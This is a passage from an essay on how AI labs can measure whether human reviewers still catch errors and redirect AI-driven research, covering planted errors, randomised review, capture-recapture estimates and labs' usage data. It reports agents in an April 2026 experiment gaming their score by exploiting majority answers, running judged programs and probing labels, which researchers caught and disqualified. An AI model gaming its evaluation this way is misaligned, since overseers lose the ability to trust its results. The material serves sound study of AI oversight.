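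Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people who press "no target" hundreds of times start to press it too soon, and notice their mistake a moment later. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave volunteers the same option with more realistic images of luggage, the volunteers still missed many rare targets. Code reviewers can also withdraw an approval, but this only helps if they realise something was wrong.

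Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers when the cases were mixed into ordinary screening images, and 12% when half of the images they read showed cancer. Their task is closer to a lab's situation than a search for tools by volunteers, but radiologists still look for a visible abnormality in a picture, while code reviewers often have to work out what a program would do. Nobody has shown that rarity has an equally large effect on that kind of reasoning.

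In the seven attempts described earlier, the only remedy that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. Using it in code review would require a supply of known errors.

### From volunteers to a lab's reviewers

The most obvious difference between these experiments and a lab is the share of items with an error, which was 12% in Skitka's flights, 50% in Le and Kunz's marketing task, and 100% in the study of teachers. Participants may soon realise that there is something to find, so their catch rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, where one change in 100 or 1,000 is seriously wrong.

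The experiments also differ from a lab's review work in time and stakes. McAleese's contractors spent 50 minutes on a single piece of code, while a lab's reviewer with a long queue may spend two minutes. Skitka's students worked for a little over an hour, too short a time to become bored the way someone might after a year of sound pull requests. But nothing bad happened if a participant approved a false claim about an imaginary shop, whereas a researcher whose own training run depends on a change has a much better reason to read it.

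Lab reviewers may also know the code far better than the participants did. The contractors had never seen it, and in the studies at Microsoft, familiarity with the code made review comments much more useful. An engineer who has worked on the data loader for two years could catch errors that both the contractors and CriticGPT would miss. Experiments on people new to the code can't rule this out, so a lab has to test its own reviewers on its own code, with its current AI reviewer running.

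Doing that under realistic conditions would take a lot of time. To include 30 errors at a rate of 1%, the lab would need 3,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of skilled work on changes that nobody intends to use. If the lab instead hid the same 30 errors among reviews people were already doing, the extra reading would take about five hours.

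## Tests inside live work: planted errors, withheld reviews and second looks

A lab can test its reviewers during their normal work. It can hide known errors among the changes they review, let some changes skip review, ask two people to review the same change separately, or trace old bugs back to the reviews that missed them. Airports have the most experience with planted tests, because their security staff look for planted weapons every day.

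### Planted threats at airports

Airport screeners use X-ray images to decide which bags to search. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare, so many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If so, the picture disappears and the screener checks the bag again; otherwise, staff search the bag. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales's *One year later* quotes a 1964 remark by Broadbent about doing something similar for radar operators and industrial inspectors.

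*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The software added a weapon to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was measuring them. Their average catch rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and then rose further.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to get past the screeners with real weapons and other prohibited items in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for planted images. Still, a screener whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher than another's had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Planted images can therefore show which screeners are better or whether a team is getting worse, but they overstate how often screeners catch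 real items.

One reason may be that planted images are sometimes easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought that about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. Detection also depends heavily on which items are planted. In the covert tests, the odds of catching the most difficult items were about an eighth of the odds for the easiest. If a lab planted easier errors this year than last, its reviewers would seem to have improved.

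Reusing items causes a similar problem. The airport replaced at least 10% of its planted images each year, so screeners saw many of them repeatedly. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the catch rate rose because screeners had become more skilled or because they recognised the images.

It takes many plants to compare individuals. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. If a certain number of plants gives reliability r, then k times as many give

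kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the images were still challenging enough. By the formula, 25 would give only 0.37, so most of the differences between people would be due to luck. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 if the score affects someone's job. Reaching that level took 159 to 324 planted images per person, depending on the half-year.

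A code reviewer would have to see about four planted errors a week for six months to reach 100, so most labs should combine results across a team and not use them to judge individuals. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, also recommend pooling data and drawing the planted items from a large collection that represents what screeners need to find.

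### Planting errors in code

Software engineers first planted errors for a different purpose, which was to estimate how many real ones a program contained. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace this method, called error seeding, to a proposal by Mills in 1972. If testers find the same share of planted and real errors, then

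real errors in total = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

Suppose testers find 80% of the planted errors and 12 real ones. If they found real errors at the same rate, there were 15, of which 3 remain. However, Briand and colleagues cite an objection by Musa and others that planted errors are much easier to find than real ones. If the testers found only 40% of the real errors, there were 30, of which 18 remain.

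A lab can reduce this problem by planting errors that have already fooled somebody. The best source is probably its own record of defects that passed review and were found later. Someone can recreate the same kind of mistake in a different part of the code so that nobody recognises it. Another source is the agents' logs, which contain mistakes that an agent later corrected. For research code, the collection should include both errors that would crash the program and errors that produce a believable wrong result, such as the duplicate filter that compares only the first 500 characters.

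A planted error must never reach the product or influence a research decision. One workable procedure is as follows:

1. A few people outside the reviewing team take a sound change and make a copy with one error in it.
2. They run the usual tests and the AI reviewer on the copy. If these catch the error, they discard it, because they want to know what people catch that automated checks miss.
3. They put the copy in a reviewer's ordinary queue. The merging software blocks every planted copy, and neither the reviewer nor any agent can override the block.
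4. The reviewer approves the copy or objects to it. Only then do they learn that it was a plant, and they go on to review the sound original.
5. The organisers delete the copy and check that no other change has reused its code.

The last step is necessary because agents often read other people's open pull requests and could copy the error into their own work. If the error is planted in an analysis rather than in code, the organisers also have to reveal it before anyone uses the result to plan the next experiment.

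Airport experience suggests another precaution in step 4. According to Buser and colleagues, a screener who has only ever seen planted weapons may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it planted nothing there. A code reviewer could make the same mistake if a tool immediately showed whether a suspicious line was planted. The reviewer should have to resolve every concern as if it were real before learning whether it was a plant.

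The lab should also count false alarms, since a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because the airport's system reported only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Other systems show images of whole bags, some of them harmless, so an airport can count false alarms. A lab can do the same by asking its experts to check a sample of reviewers' objections to ordinary changes.

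Planted errors of this kind imitate honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues separately propose controlled experiments to measure how often a lab's oversight would catch an AI system instructed to subvert the lab's research.

### Planting makes people more alert

Airports use planted images partly to keep screeners attentive, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. This helps security but complicates measurement. In the earlier example of a lab that merges 1,000 changes a month, 10 serious errors reach the human reviewer, and ten plants a month would double the number. If the AI improves and only one real error a month reaches the reviewer, plants will outnumber real errors by ten to one, and reviewers may catch a much larger share of errors than they would without the plants.

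In principle, a lab could measure this effect by randomly assigning teams to different planting rates, such as 5 errors per 1,000 changes for some and 20 for others. If reviewers catch 25% of the planted errors at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one, their catch rate without planting is probably below 25%. But detecting that difference reliably would take about 330 planted errors at each rate, which would require about 65,000 changes at the lower rate.

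Most labs will have to accept some uncertainty and treat the catch rate on planted errors as an upper limit on the catch rate for real ones. If reviewers who know that errors have been planted catch only 3% of them, they are unlikely to do better on real errors. If they catch 90%, they may still miss many real errors that are subtler or unexpected. Labs can at least compare one month with the next if they keep the planting rate and the mix of difficulty constant.

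### Withholding review at random

A catch rate doesn't show how much worse the results would be without review, since a colleague might have found the same errors later. A lab can measure this by letting some changes skip human review and comparing the results with those of reviewed changes.

The lab first decides which changes are low-risk. It could exclude any that affect security, customer data or the training of a major model, and any that it couldn't quickly undo. Once an eligible change passes its automated checks, software decides at random whether a person reviews it. The author learns of the decision only after submitting the change, so it can't affect how carefully they checked the agent's work. Later, experts examine both groups equally closely without knowing which changes had a reviewer. The lab sets an end date in advance, and also sets the number of serious errors that would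 make it stop early.

An informal trial can easily become permanent. The software consultancy Atomic Object described a client team that made human review optional and required only an AI tool's approval, but agreed to keep asking people to review riskier changes. In *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, a team member reports that most of the rules lapsed within a few weeks and that people stopped requesting reviewers even for the riskier changes. This is a single account, but it is a good reason to let software decide which changes skip review and when the trial ends.

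The web-hosting company Vercel tried skipping review on a larger scale. Its report *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* says that 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review and engineers reverted none of them. They reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk pull requests that people did review, or 0.39%. Vercel rolled back one release during the experiment because it caused an incident. Vercel's software had classified the change responsible as high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

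Vercel concluded that skipping review made no measurable difference, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate one. If review had no effect, both reverts would still have landed in the reviewed group by chance about 19% of the time. Vercel would have needed about 6,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the revert rate from 0.39% to 0.78%. Reverts also include only the mistakes somebody noticed, and the comparison is fair only if the changes that skipped review were chosen at random.

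### How many changes or plants a test needs

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a lab needs roughly this many items in each group:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the lab an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The formula gives the earlier figures of about 15,000 and 150,000 changes for comparing work with and without review, and much smaller numbers for tests that use planted errors.

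| Rates to distinguish | Number needed in each group or period |
|---|---|
| 10 and 7 escaped errors per 1,000 changes | 14,700 changes |
| 1 and 0.7 escaped errors per 1,000 changes | 148,000 changes |
| 30% and 20% of planted errors caught | 291 planted errors |
| 30% and 15% of planted errors caught | 118 planted errors |
| 30% and 3% of planted errors caught | 26 planted errors |

A test that withholds review from some changes needs far more changes than one that plants errors. Every planted error tests the reviewer, but serious errors are rare in ordinary work, so nearly every change in both the reviewed and unreviewed groups is fine and provides no evidence about the effect of review.

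At 1,000 changes a month, the lab would need almost two and a half years to fill both groups of 14,700. Examining each change for half an hour would take experts 14,700 hours. The group without review would also contain about 44 extra serious errors. It would be sensible to limit the trial to low-risk changes, but errors would probably be even rarer among them, so the groups would have to be larger. The result also wouldn't apply to the risky changes, where review probably matters most.

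At ten a month, the lab could plant 26 errors in less than three months, though preparing convincing errors would probably take longer than reviewing them. The formula is only approximate for such small numbers, so 35 planted errors in each period would be safer. Even then, the test would detect only a very large fall in the catch rate. To detect a fall from 30% to 15%, the lab would need to plant errors for about a year in each period.

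For risky changes, a lab can add review at random rather than remove it. Every change gets the usual reviewer, and a random half also get an experienced specialist with an hour to spend. The lab then compares how many errors get past review in each half. This measures what extra care contributes, not what ordinary review contributes, but every change still gets ordinary review. Randomising inside a working review system is practical. In a related approach, Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial within a company's live code review to study whether flagging the riskiest changes led to more thorough review by better-qualified people. They also tracked measures meant to reveal unwanted side effects.

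### Two independent reviewers

A lab can use a second look, which requires no planted errors, to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Two people review the same work without talking to each other. The second sees it exactly as the agent submitted it, without the first reviewer's comments or corrections. Someone then compares their lists, removes false alarms and matches up errors that the two described differently.

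Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first reviewer's 12, or half. If they also found half of all the errors, then their 10 must be half of the total, which is therefore 20. Together the two found 16 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) ÷ errors found by both

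This is called a capture-recapture estimate because biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then count the marked animals in a second catch. Engineers began using it for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

The overlap also gives each reviewer's catch rate on real errors. The first reviewer found 6 of the 10 errors that the second found, so the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%. The second reviewer's is about 50%.

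When the counts are small, the reviewers may find no errors in common, and the formula then divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. In the example this gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

A more serious problem is that some errors are harder to notice than others. Suppose the work contained another 10 errors that neither reviewer could have found, because neither knew about an undocumented rule for handling the data. Their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 20, but there would be 30 errors, with 14 left instead of 4. In the earlier formula for two checkers, their misses would have a positive covariance. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer looks only for security problems and the other only for statistical mistakes, because they would find few errors in common even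 if together they found nearly everything.

Briand and colleagues tested how much this matters. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had separately inspected documents specifying what a piece of software should do, each with between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of two or more inspectors from those who had read a document, and compared each team's estimate of the number of defects with the true number. With two inspectors, the standard estimate was typically 45% too low, so a document with 20 defects would have got an estimate of 11. With three inspectors, it was still 34% too low. The researchers recommend using at least four inspectors and a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.

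They also tried to correct the estimates for two or three inspectors using the average error on other documents. The corrected estimates were about right on average but still far too low for some documents and too high for others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the uncorrected method underestimated the remaining faults, but they had more success with a correction based on past experience.

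The method may still be good enough for deciding whether somebody should look again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors have found 20. Their organisation wants inspections to find at least 57% of defects. If the estimate is 20% too low, the inspectors will think there are 24 defects and that they have found 83% of them, when they have found 67%. Both percentages are above the target, so they will still be right not to inspect the document again.

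El-Emam and Laitenberger then simulated 1,000 two-person inspections in each of 48 situations, with different levels of skill and difficulty. Chapman's version worked best and led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting again. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* reached a similar conclusion about defects that occurred naturally in students' documents. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but they still helped show which documents needed another inspection.

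All of these studies used documents with many defects. Serious errors in a lab's code are much rarer. If 10 in 1,000 changes have one and each of two reviewers catches 30% of them, both will catch the same error an average of 0.9 times per 1,000 changes. To have 6 errors in common, as in the example, they would both have to review about 6,700 changes. At ten minutes per change, the second reviewer would need about 1,100 hours.

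If both reviewers catch only 3% of errors, they will both find the same error about once in 110,000 changes. The method therefore stops working when reviewers approve everything and find almost nothing, which is the situation a lab most needs to detect. An expert with much more time could serve as the second reviewer. If the expert finds 20 errors and the ordinary reviewers had found one of them, the ordinary reviewers' catch rate is around 5%, and the lab doesn't need to estimate the total number of errors to work this out.

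An AI reviewer is a cheaper second reader. If a person records a verdict before seeing the AI's comments, the lab can sort the errors into those found by only the person, only the AI, or both. The errors only the person found are roughly what the person adds to the AI's review. Two copies of the same model are a poor choice for a capture-recapture estimate, because they would probably find mostly the same errors, and the formula would then give an estimate of almost no remaining errors.

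### Tracing defects back to their reviews

A lab can also investigate how known defects got through review. Chan and colleagues propose doing this regularly for a random selection of pull requests, experimental analyses and records of training-run monitoring. The lab would record whether a person reviewed the work and how closely, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the work had, how serious they were, and when someone found them. It could then see whether defects become more common under the same level of review.

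Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the most laborious ways to track oversight. The lab has to label which work came from AI, even though people and AI often write parts of the same change. It also has to decide what counts as a defect, which is fairly easy for code but can be controversial for a scientific conclusion. Investigating a defect can also be slow. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug that made Claude Code forgetful, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce.

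Once a lab has found the change that introduced a defect, it can replay the review with a different reviewer. Anthropic did this on a larger scale with bugs that had led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, and estimated that its AI reviewer would have found roughly one in three of them if it had checked every change. The monitoring company Datadog ran a similar test with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. It reconstructed old pull requests that had contributed to incidents and asked the engineers responsible for the incidents whether Codex's comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the total, according to *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026), a customer story published by OpenAI.

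Both results show only what AI adds to human review, because every bug in these sets had escaped the people involved. To measure what people add, a lab should collect errors that human reviewers caught before merging and run its current AI reviewer on the original versions. If the AI misses 20 out of 100, those 20 are errors that only people caught. The errors should be recent, since the model might have seen the corrected code for older ones in training.

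Replays can also make the new reviewer look more useful than it would be in practice. Datadog's engineers knew what had gone wrong, so they could pick out the one comment that mattered. During the original review, the same comment might have appeared alongside 14 trivial ones. A fairer test would mix the faulty changes with sound ones of similar size and give them, along with the AI's comments, to people who don't know the history. The lab could then measure how many faulty changes those people stop and how many sound ones they hold up.

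Retrospectives leave out any defect that nobody has found, such as the faulty duplicate filter in the earlier example. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab's existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI ones, which would make the AI's work look safer than it is. Recent work also looks better than it should, because people have had less time to find its defects. To compare this spring's reviews with last spring's, a lab should count only defects found within the same period after merging, such as 90 days.

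## Measuring whether people still redirect research

Planted errors can show how many mistakes reviewers catch, because the errors are known in advance. Research plans have no known correct answer to compare against, and labs rarely run both the plan they chose and the one it replaced.

Running both takes a lot of work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) describes 35 new ideas that took expert researchers an average of 103 hours each to implement and test. Results may also arrive months after the decision, when the lab has new models and different priorities. A single result is also weak evidence of whether the decision was sensible, because luck can affect the outcome.

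Researchers now have more ideas to choose from. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a shift toward safer questions. Anthropic also has far more new ideas than it can pursue. According to its economic research, people still make most of the planning decisions in a typical Claude Code session, but that doesn't show their plans are better than the ones Claude would have chosen.

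### Next steps chosen by models and by researchers

Anthropic has compared some of its researchers' decisions with what its models would have done. It looked at Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher took a detour that led the session off course before it got back on track. Several Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

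The judge preferred Opus 4.5's step, from the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time in April 2026. Each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points, but luck alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

A score of 50% here means that about half the time the judge preferred the model's suggestion to a choice already known to have gone badly, not that the model chooses next steps as well as a researcher does. Anthropic also tested 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20% of those comparisons. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would win half of the comparisons in a mixture of the two sets only if detours made up more than two-thirds of it, and researchers presumably don't go wrong that often.

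Hindsight favours the model in the detour set, because the researcher's step was known to have led to a detour, whereas nobody had tried the model's step, so it had no failures on record. Some of the detours may have been reasonable choices that turned out badly. Among the strong moves, hindsight favours the researcher. The 64% therefore probably overstates how often the model made the better decision at the time, and the 20% probably understates it. A Claude judge might also favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the result for strong moves shows that it doesn't always favour the model's.

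The comparison is more useful for tracking models over time than for measuring what people contribute. To measure people's contribution, a lab would have to choose decision points at random, without regard to how they turned out. It would also need to know how much better one choice was than the other, because a researcher who is slightly worse than the model on nine decisions but saves a month of work on the tenth is still worth consulting.

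### What people contributed to the April 2026 experiment

Anthropic's April 2026 project gave agents much more freedom. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model, the student, using only the guidance of a weaker one, the teacher. Their score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score of a student trained on correct answers − teacher's score)

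Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time. A method that gets the student to 70% recovers half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112.

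People chose the problem and the scoring rule for both teams, so the teams' scores can't show how much those choices contributed, though it was probably a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the company deliberately picked a problem with a single, objective measure of success, which most problems in AI safety lack.

The experiment does give a rough measure of another human contribution, assigning starting directions. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. A second team of nine agents, which had no assigned directions, soon settled on a few similar approaches and recovered a little under 69%, almost three times as much as the human researchers. Assigning directions therefore added roughly 30 percentage points, though some of that could be luck because there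 was only one team in each condition.

The benefit may have come from variety rather than good judgement. If so, a program that assigned topics at random might have done as well. Wen, Qiu and colleagues raise this possibility. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because the ideas again clustered around a few approaches. These ideas were detailed proposals, so the result doesn't show whether Claude could have written equally useful vague directions.

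In preliminary runs, agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps than when they let the agents organise their own work. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If each plan had needed a researcher's approval, the lab might never have tried some of these directions.

Besides setting the direction, the researchers caught agents cheating. On a maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries. Without that check, the lab could have mistaken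 a way of gaming the test for a research finding.

The agents' legitimate methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on a new maths dataset and 47% on a coding dataset. The second-best recovered 75% on maths and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method poorly.

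The 97% therefore shows that agents could do very well on a measure people had given them, but somebody still had to decide whether it was the right one. A researcher who had insisted from the start on testing every method on several datasets and a larger model might have changed the outcome more than any of the agents' ideas did.

### Predicting which idea will work

If people improve research by choosing among ideas, they should be able to tell which ones are likely to work. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this by showing experts pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asking which had done better on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 pairs, five to a pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers also trained a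 version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers. It was right 64.4% of the time.

That is a difference of only seven pairs. The experts also averaged nine minutes per judgement and worked from summaries of other people's ideas, so researchers who had spent months on a problem might have done better. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but this overstates how well people did, because the researchers chose the best experts by their answers to the same pairs.

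On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time, while leading models without the extra training did no better than chance. The trained system also got 21 of 33 comparisons right for unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI. This test is fairer because the answers weren't online, but someone guessing at random could quite easily get 21 out of 33.

Newer work suggests that the necessary training takes few resources. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on most of them picked the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The researchers graded each pair's difficulty by the gap between the two ideas' scores. Even the hard pairs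 were about one standard deviation apart, and the dataset excluded any closer than 0.8. Labs may most want advice on those excluded pairs. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have improved on the model's choices.

A lab could run its own version with few extra resources. Before each experiment, it would record separate predictions from the researcher and a trained model about which of two plans would do better. It could check these predictions whenever it ran both plans anyway. It could also run a few rejected plans, chosen at random, to avoid testing only ideas that people already liked.

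Predicting which idea will win assumes that somebody has chosen a goal worth pursuing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in biology tests, the model tended to extend whatever framing the user supplied, so weak questions led to weak answers. Prediction tests can't detect the contribution of a person who replaces a weak question with a better one.

### Replaying a decision

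A lab could measure redirection more directly by running the path not taken. A replay test would work as follows:

1. Whenever a person changes an agent's plan, software saves the code, data, logs and messages as they stood just before, along with the agent's plan and the person's instruction.
2. The lab later picks some of these moments at random. From each saved state, it starts some agents with the instruction and others without it, using the same model and the same budget. Nobody helps either group after that.
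3. Someone removes the instruction and any other clues from the results. Judges who weren't involved compare the two sets without knowing which is which.

Anthropic already has much of what a replay test would need. Its internal test CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A second model compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. A replay test would use similar snapshots, but agents would also need to be able to continue the work, not just diagnose a problem.

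Suppose an agent plans to spend 40 hours tuning the duplicate filter from the earlier example, and a researcher tells it to change the mix of data sources instead. The lab runs four agents with the instruction and four without, each for 40 hours, and scores the small models they produce. At the April experiment's rate of $22 per agent-hour, which included training small models, the test costs 8 × 40 × $22, or $7,040.

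Suppose the agents with the instruction score 1.2 points higher on average. Agents that start from the same state won't all get the same result, and if their scores have a standard deviation of one point, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.9. The lab would have spent $7,040 and still not know whether the instruction helped.

The lab could learn more about redirection in general by replaying many decisions. Suppose the true benefit varies between decisions with a standard deviation of two points. Replaying 30 decisions with eight agents each would cost about $211,000 and measure the average benefit to within about 0.8 points. For the same money, the lab could replay 120 decisions with two agents each, one with the instruction and one without, and measure the average to within about 0.4 points.

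The time and compute required limit which decisions a lab can replay. It can repeat 40 hours of work on small models, but not a large training run or a year spent on one research question. The test is therefore biased toward decisions that can be scored within days. Agents may improve fastest at those decisions, because they can practise them with quick feedback.

Quick scores can also be misleading. If a reviewer tells the agents to remove the lab's test questions from the training data, as in the earlier example, their model's test score will probably fall because it no longer trains on the answers. Agents without the instruction will keep the questions and score higher, so an automatic comparison would record a good decision as a mistake. Expert judges could avoid this by inspecting the data as well as the scores, but their time would add to the cost and they might disagree about which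 result was better.

### Asking about high-stakes decisions

For decisions that are too large to replay, a lab can at least record who shaped them. Chan and colleagues propose a survey about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. The people responsible would report whether AI had:

- generated the options they chose from
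- supplied analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the documents
- made recommendations that they "adopted without significant modification"
- flagged a risk that changed the decision

They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe how they oversaw it. A lab could add these questions to the form that people already sign before a major training run.

The question about adopted recommendations comes closest to measuring redirection. If people almost always adopt the AI's recommendation unchanged, they are no longer redirecting the work at that stage. But a high adoption rate could mean either that they are adopting good recommendations after careful thought or that they are approving whatever they receive. Counts of how often people step in on ordinary tasks are ambiguous in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that the survey doesn't measure the quality of decisions,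 and that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A lab would also have to define "significant", since halving a training budget is a very different change from trimming it by 2%.

The answers would be more informative if people wrote down their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. The lab could then tell who had reached the same conclusion independently and who had changed their mind or had no view of their own. Where the two choices differed, the lab could record which one prevailed and ask independent experts a year later how the decision had turned out.

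The number of decisions will be small. If a lab makes 40 a year and the share of recommendations that people adopt unchanged rises from 50% to 70%, the increase could still be due to chance. The survey may also be hard for outsiders to use, because Chan and colleagues expect the answers to reveal a company's strategy. They suggest that governments could collect the answers confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals, but a total could hide one lab where people had stopped changing the recommendations.

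## What the labs' own usage data show

Replays and surveys would take extra work, but labs already log how their staff use AI agents. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published figures from these logs. Some are intervention rates, meaning the share of AI tasks in which a person steps in to correct, stop or steer the work. Others measure how long agents run, or how much of the work AI leads. Each company defines its measures differently, so readers can't use the figures to rank the companies.

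### OpenAI's agent-workdays and interventions

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the total running time of agents in OpenAI's research organisation with the hours its people worked. By mid-August 2026, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time. Before June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked.

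That comes to about 25 hours of agent work a day for the average member of staff, which is possible because agents run in parallel. Someone who spent two hours a day checking this work would have just under five minutes for each hour of it. Some people have far more to check than others. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

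Running time doesn't measure output, because an agent stuck on a bug for six hours adds six hours to the total, while a faster model that finishes the same job sooner reduces it. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) described the 3.1 days as "research output", but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown a matching increase in scientific results.

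OpenAI also published an intervention rate, which is closer to what a lab needs to know about its reviewers. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It then grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Kahn's article gives the four to eight hours as the time the agents took, but agents can be much faster or slower than people.

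This measure counts a task once if anyone stepped in at all, whether the researcher supplied one missing file name or rescued the task a dozen times.

OpenAI found that agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Part of such a rise is simple arithmetic, because a longer task has more moments at which someone could step in. If the chance of an intervention is p for each hour's worth of work, and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one intervention in n hours is

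1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If people had an 11% chance of intervening in each hour of work, they would intervene in 11% of one-hour tasks, 50% of six-hour tasks and 85% of sixteen-hour tasks. The share of tasks with an intervention could therefore rise just because researchers were handing over longer tasks, even if the agents needed no more help per hour.

The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it can't show how many of them succeeded because a person intervened. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them with a person stepping in. If all 33 would otherwise have failed, people raised successes from 27 to 60. If all 33 would have succeeded anyway, people added no successes and may have caused some of the 40 failures.

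OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. To partly support this, it sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development. The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. But agents could shape many decisions while writing very little about them, because a recommendation to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines.

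### Anthropic's index of who leads the work

Epoch AI also has a scale for how much of a task AI does, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, compares the scale to the levels used for self-driving cars. AI assists at the lower levels and collaborates in the middle. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

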